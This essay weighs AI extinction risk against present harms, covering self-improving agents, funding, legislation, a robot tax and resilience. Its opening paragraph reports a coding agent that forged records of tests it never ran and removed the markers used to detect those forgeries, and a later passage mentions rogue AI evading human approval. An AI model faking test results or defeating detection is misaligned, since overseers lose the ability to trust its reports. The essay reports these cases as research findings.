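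Their system was a coding agent that examined the logs of its performance, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and took the test again. The researchers kept every working version, including the worse ones, so the agent could return to an earlier version and try different changes. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-Bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. It also sometimes forged records of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries.

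The agent had improved only the software around an AI model, not the model itself, so the experiment was still a long way from an AI building its successor. In his March 2026 column on reliability, Kahn described a follow-up called "hyperagents", which could also change how they improved themselves. Some of the methods they discovered in one field sped up their learning in others.

As evidence, Altman cited scientists who reported being two or three times more productive with AI. If AI researchers gain as much, the first half of the feedback loop that Kahn had thought distant is already in place. In its November 2026 review, METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which is further evidence of this.

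In an explosion, each generation of models would take less time to develop than the one before, so a one-time doubling of the speed of research would not be enough. If a new generation used to take twelve months and every one now takes six, progress is faster but steady. If instead the first took twelve months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, an endless series of generations would fit into five years. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity, or experiments that cannot be hurried, would slow the process at some point. Altman's figure describes a single gain, so it cannot show whether research will keep speeding up.

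In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described the laboratories as close to automating their research cycle, with humans still involved. Anthropic wrote that summer that fully self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", according to Der Spiegel (2026).

Kahn could still be right that AGI will not arrive before 2029, but his expectation of gradual progress afterwards is harder to defend now than in 2024.

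## Whether concern about extinction draws effort from present harms

If AGI might come sooner than Kahn expected in 2024, there is more reason to prepare for it now, though doing so could take money and people from other work. Kahn wrote in his launch essay that some effort to remove the existential risk would be wise, but that it must not "distract or crowd out" work on AI's more immediate challenges.

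Kahn gave this as a warning and did not say that crowding out had already happened. The essay offers no evidence either way. Distraction and crowding out are also different effects. Stories about extinction might distract voters and journalists, while grants and jobs in one field might crowd out those in another. Lawmakers' time is limited as well. Evidence about one of these effects does not settle the others, because the public could worry about both extinction and present harms even if a rich foundation moved all its grants to one of them.

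### The critics' case

Many people who work on present harms go further than Kahn and say the distraction is already happening. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects their arguments. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about rules for their own industry.

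*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists compare AI with nuclear weapons, yet use an arms race and "speculative" existential risks as a pretext for discarding defence safety thresholds established in the nuclear age. If so, talk of extinction could leave people less safe from both present and future dangers.

The UK House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem before large language models existed. This is the critics' best point, because the people whom AI already harms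 often have little influence over research budgets, so even a small shift of attention could hurt them a lot.

### Bengio's reply

Garrison Lovely, who interviewed Bengio for Obsolete, asked him about the objection that existential risk was "sucking all the air out of the room". Lovely summarized Bengio's reply as saying that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. Bengio said "we don't have to choose" and compared the dispute to climate policy, where countries must cut emissions and also adapt to the warming they can no longer prevent.

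Bengio had already spent eight years working with social scientists and philosophers on AI's effects on society, and he saw his concern about extinction as a continuation of that work. He thought that concentrated power lay behind many present harms as well as future ones. He wanted regulations to cover cyberattacks, disinformation and human rights violations as well as loss of control. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

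This answers anyone who wants to abandon work on extinction altogether, but Kahn also wants work on both extinction and present harms, and he worries about how to divide the effort. A government that accepts the need for both wind farms and sea walls still has to decide which to build with the next billion dollars.

### Public attention

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines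 in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between the groups that read them.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. That result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number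 of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could be alarmed by all of them without having to choose between them, as anyone with a fixed budget must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that concern about extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

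Warnings about extinction may not even attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised them least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. On this evidence, a campaigner who fears rogue AI might recruit more supporters by talking about jobs and children.

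### Money and talent

Spending is a better test of Kahn's fear, because money spent on one risk can't be spent on another, but the evidence is thin. Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That phrase could cover fraud, unemployment or engineered pandemics. Without a breakdown by type of risk, the figure cannot show whether one kind of work is gaining at the expense of another.

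Work on extinction and work on present harms may both be losing more effort to the development of more powerful AI than to each other. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes spending on the institutions needed to absorb AI as a tiny fraction of spending on its capabilities. Critics say talk of extinction adds to this imbalance by making AI sound more impressive. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing alarm. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

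Researchers are only partly interchangeable. A lawyer who challenges unfair welfare decisions could not easily switch to studying deception in neural networks, so hiring more people to study deception need not take anyone away from welfare cases. Competition is more likely over people who can do both kinds of work, such as the engineers who test models.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) agreed with Kahn. It argued that, because resources were limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Part of its reasoning was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. METR's November 2026 review of automated research at Anthropic makes that premise untenable. Its point that work on today's misaligned models may provide clues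 about controlling later ones has held up better, and it means some of the money can serve both purposes.

### Lawmaking

Concern about extinction has not generally led lawmakers to neglect present harms. In 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues note, Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. He therefore has a stake in the argument, but anyone can check which bills Newsom signed and vetoed.

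That record continued after the paper appeared. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 243, which sets safety rules for companion chatbots. California's legislature had passed both in the same session. Internationally, Britain's 2023 summit concentrated on existential risk, but Brookings observed that policymakers had moved away from it by the Paris summit of 2025.

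In Washington, opposition to any regulation of AI may be a bigger obstacle than competition between the two causes. In an article for The American Prospect, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote that the only major AI proposal to advance in that Congress was a failed attempt to stop states from regulating the industry. Casar was arguing for a tax he had proposed, so he had a reason to stress how little Congress had done. But a ban on state regulation could have blocked rules against both catastrophe and everyday harms.

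### What a 1% risk would justify

Even if concern about extinction has not drawn effort from present harms so far, someone has to decide how much "some effort" should be. Calling the risk "remote" does not settle that, because even a 1% chance (an invented figure) of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

But 80 million expected deaths is the size of the problem, and a budget should depend on what additional money would achieve. Suppose another $1 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.999%, saving 80,000 expected lives. Suppose also that faulty medical AI is certain to kill 200,000 people without more spending, and that the same $1 billion would prevent half of those deaths. The money would then do more good in medicine, even though the extinction risk involves 400 times as many expected deaths. If the research lowered the extinction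 risk by twice as much, it would save more expected lives than the medical spending.

The answer also depends on how much is already spent on each problem. The first teams to work on a neglected problem can pursue the most promising ideas, and later teams usually achieve less with the same money. It could therefore be right to give the next dollar to the smaller field, even if that field should never become the larger of the two.

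The difference in certainty is harder to account for. Investigators can count deaths from faulty medical software and check whether a reform reduced them, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from 1% to 0.999%. Funders could spend money on extinction research for years without knowing whether it had worked. This is a good reason for Kahn's caution, and also a reason to prefer research whose results people can check along the way, such as better methods for detecting hidden aims in a model.

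Many of the harms Kahn cares about, such as weaker thinking skills and greater inequality, do not kill anyone. A funder has to make a value judgement to compare them with a risk of death, and Kahn doesn't say how to make it. He also doesn't estimate what more effort would achieve. His rule is a sensible warning against neglect, but treating it as a ban on ever moving money from one kind of work to the other would be a mistake.

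### Remedies that serve both ends

The choice is easier when one measure reduces several risks. At the launch event, Kahn called for agencies with the power to "look over the shoulder" of technology companies. An inspector with access to a company's models could check whether a chatbot secretly favours advertisers and whether it has dangerous abilities. But the two checks would need different experts, so the agency's managers would still face Kahn's problem when dividing up the staff.

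Keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions also helps with both present harms and extinction risk. A loan officer who can overrule a model protects an individual applicant, and requiring an officer's approval for a nuclear launch protects everyone. Human oversight protects less against a rogue AI, which might act without approval or persuade someone to give it.

Some sceptics argue that AI becomes an existential danger only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, and that since society should tackle these anyway, separate work on superintelligence is hardly needed. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They reply that people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a hostile superintelligence.

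### The robot tax

Kahn's robot tax addresses only near-term harms. It would apply to companies that automate and lay off workers while their profits grow. He told Alation that a failing business that cut jobs to survive would be exempt. Some economists had suggested more complicated versions that would require officials to work out the competitive advantage of automation over people. Kahn preferred a cruder test that did not require proof that AI had caused the layoffs.

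Existing tax rules give some support to the idea. Bill Gates pointed out in August 2026 that American employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot immediately as a business expense, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn's tax would counter this incentive to automate, but only at companies with workers to dismiss. A new company that relied on AI from the start would pay nothing, and an older one could avoid the tax by not replacing people who left.

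His interviewer, Satyen Sangani, thought the tax might have unintended effects. He cited an American law that made food companies label products containing sesame. Many manufacturers responded by adding sesame flour to everything, because that was easier than cleaning their production lines.

The tax would do little about extinction, because it depends on layoffs rather than on what a model can do. A company could train a dangerous system while hiring more staff. Campaigns for the tax and for inspections would also compete for the same legislators' time, so near-term aims could crowd out work on existential risk, and vice versa.

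### Resilience as a third priority

Kahn sorts AI's dangers largely by whether they are already here, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start with the available defences. They want a broad portfolio in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents. Banks that can detect a cloned voice and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA would both contribute to it.

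They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which sets out the view of AI as a "normal technology", gives a reason for urgency. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, but an attacker can start causing harm without that delay.

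Kapoor and colleagues' approach removes part of Kahn's dilemma. DNA screening would make an attack harder for a terrorist today and for a rogue AI later, so a government could justify paying for it without agreeing on the odds of extinction. They would probably be less happy with some of Kahn's other remedies. They criticise people who make slowing AI's capabilities the main way to keep society safe, an approach that has something in common with Kahn's ban on uncontrolled superintelligence. They also criticise people who protect existing professions from disruption for its own sake, and his robot tax has something in common with that.

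Resilience is most useful when people survive a disaster and can learn from it. It is therefore better suited to fraud, cyberattacks and even pandemics than to a superintelligence that could defeat every defence at once. Resilience may also not stay neglected for long. If the OpenAI Foundation spends its $25 billion as promised, finding good uses for the money could become harder than raising it.
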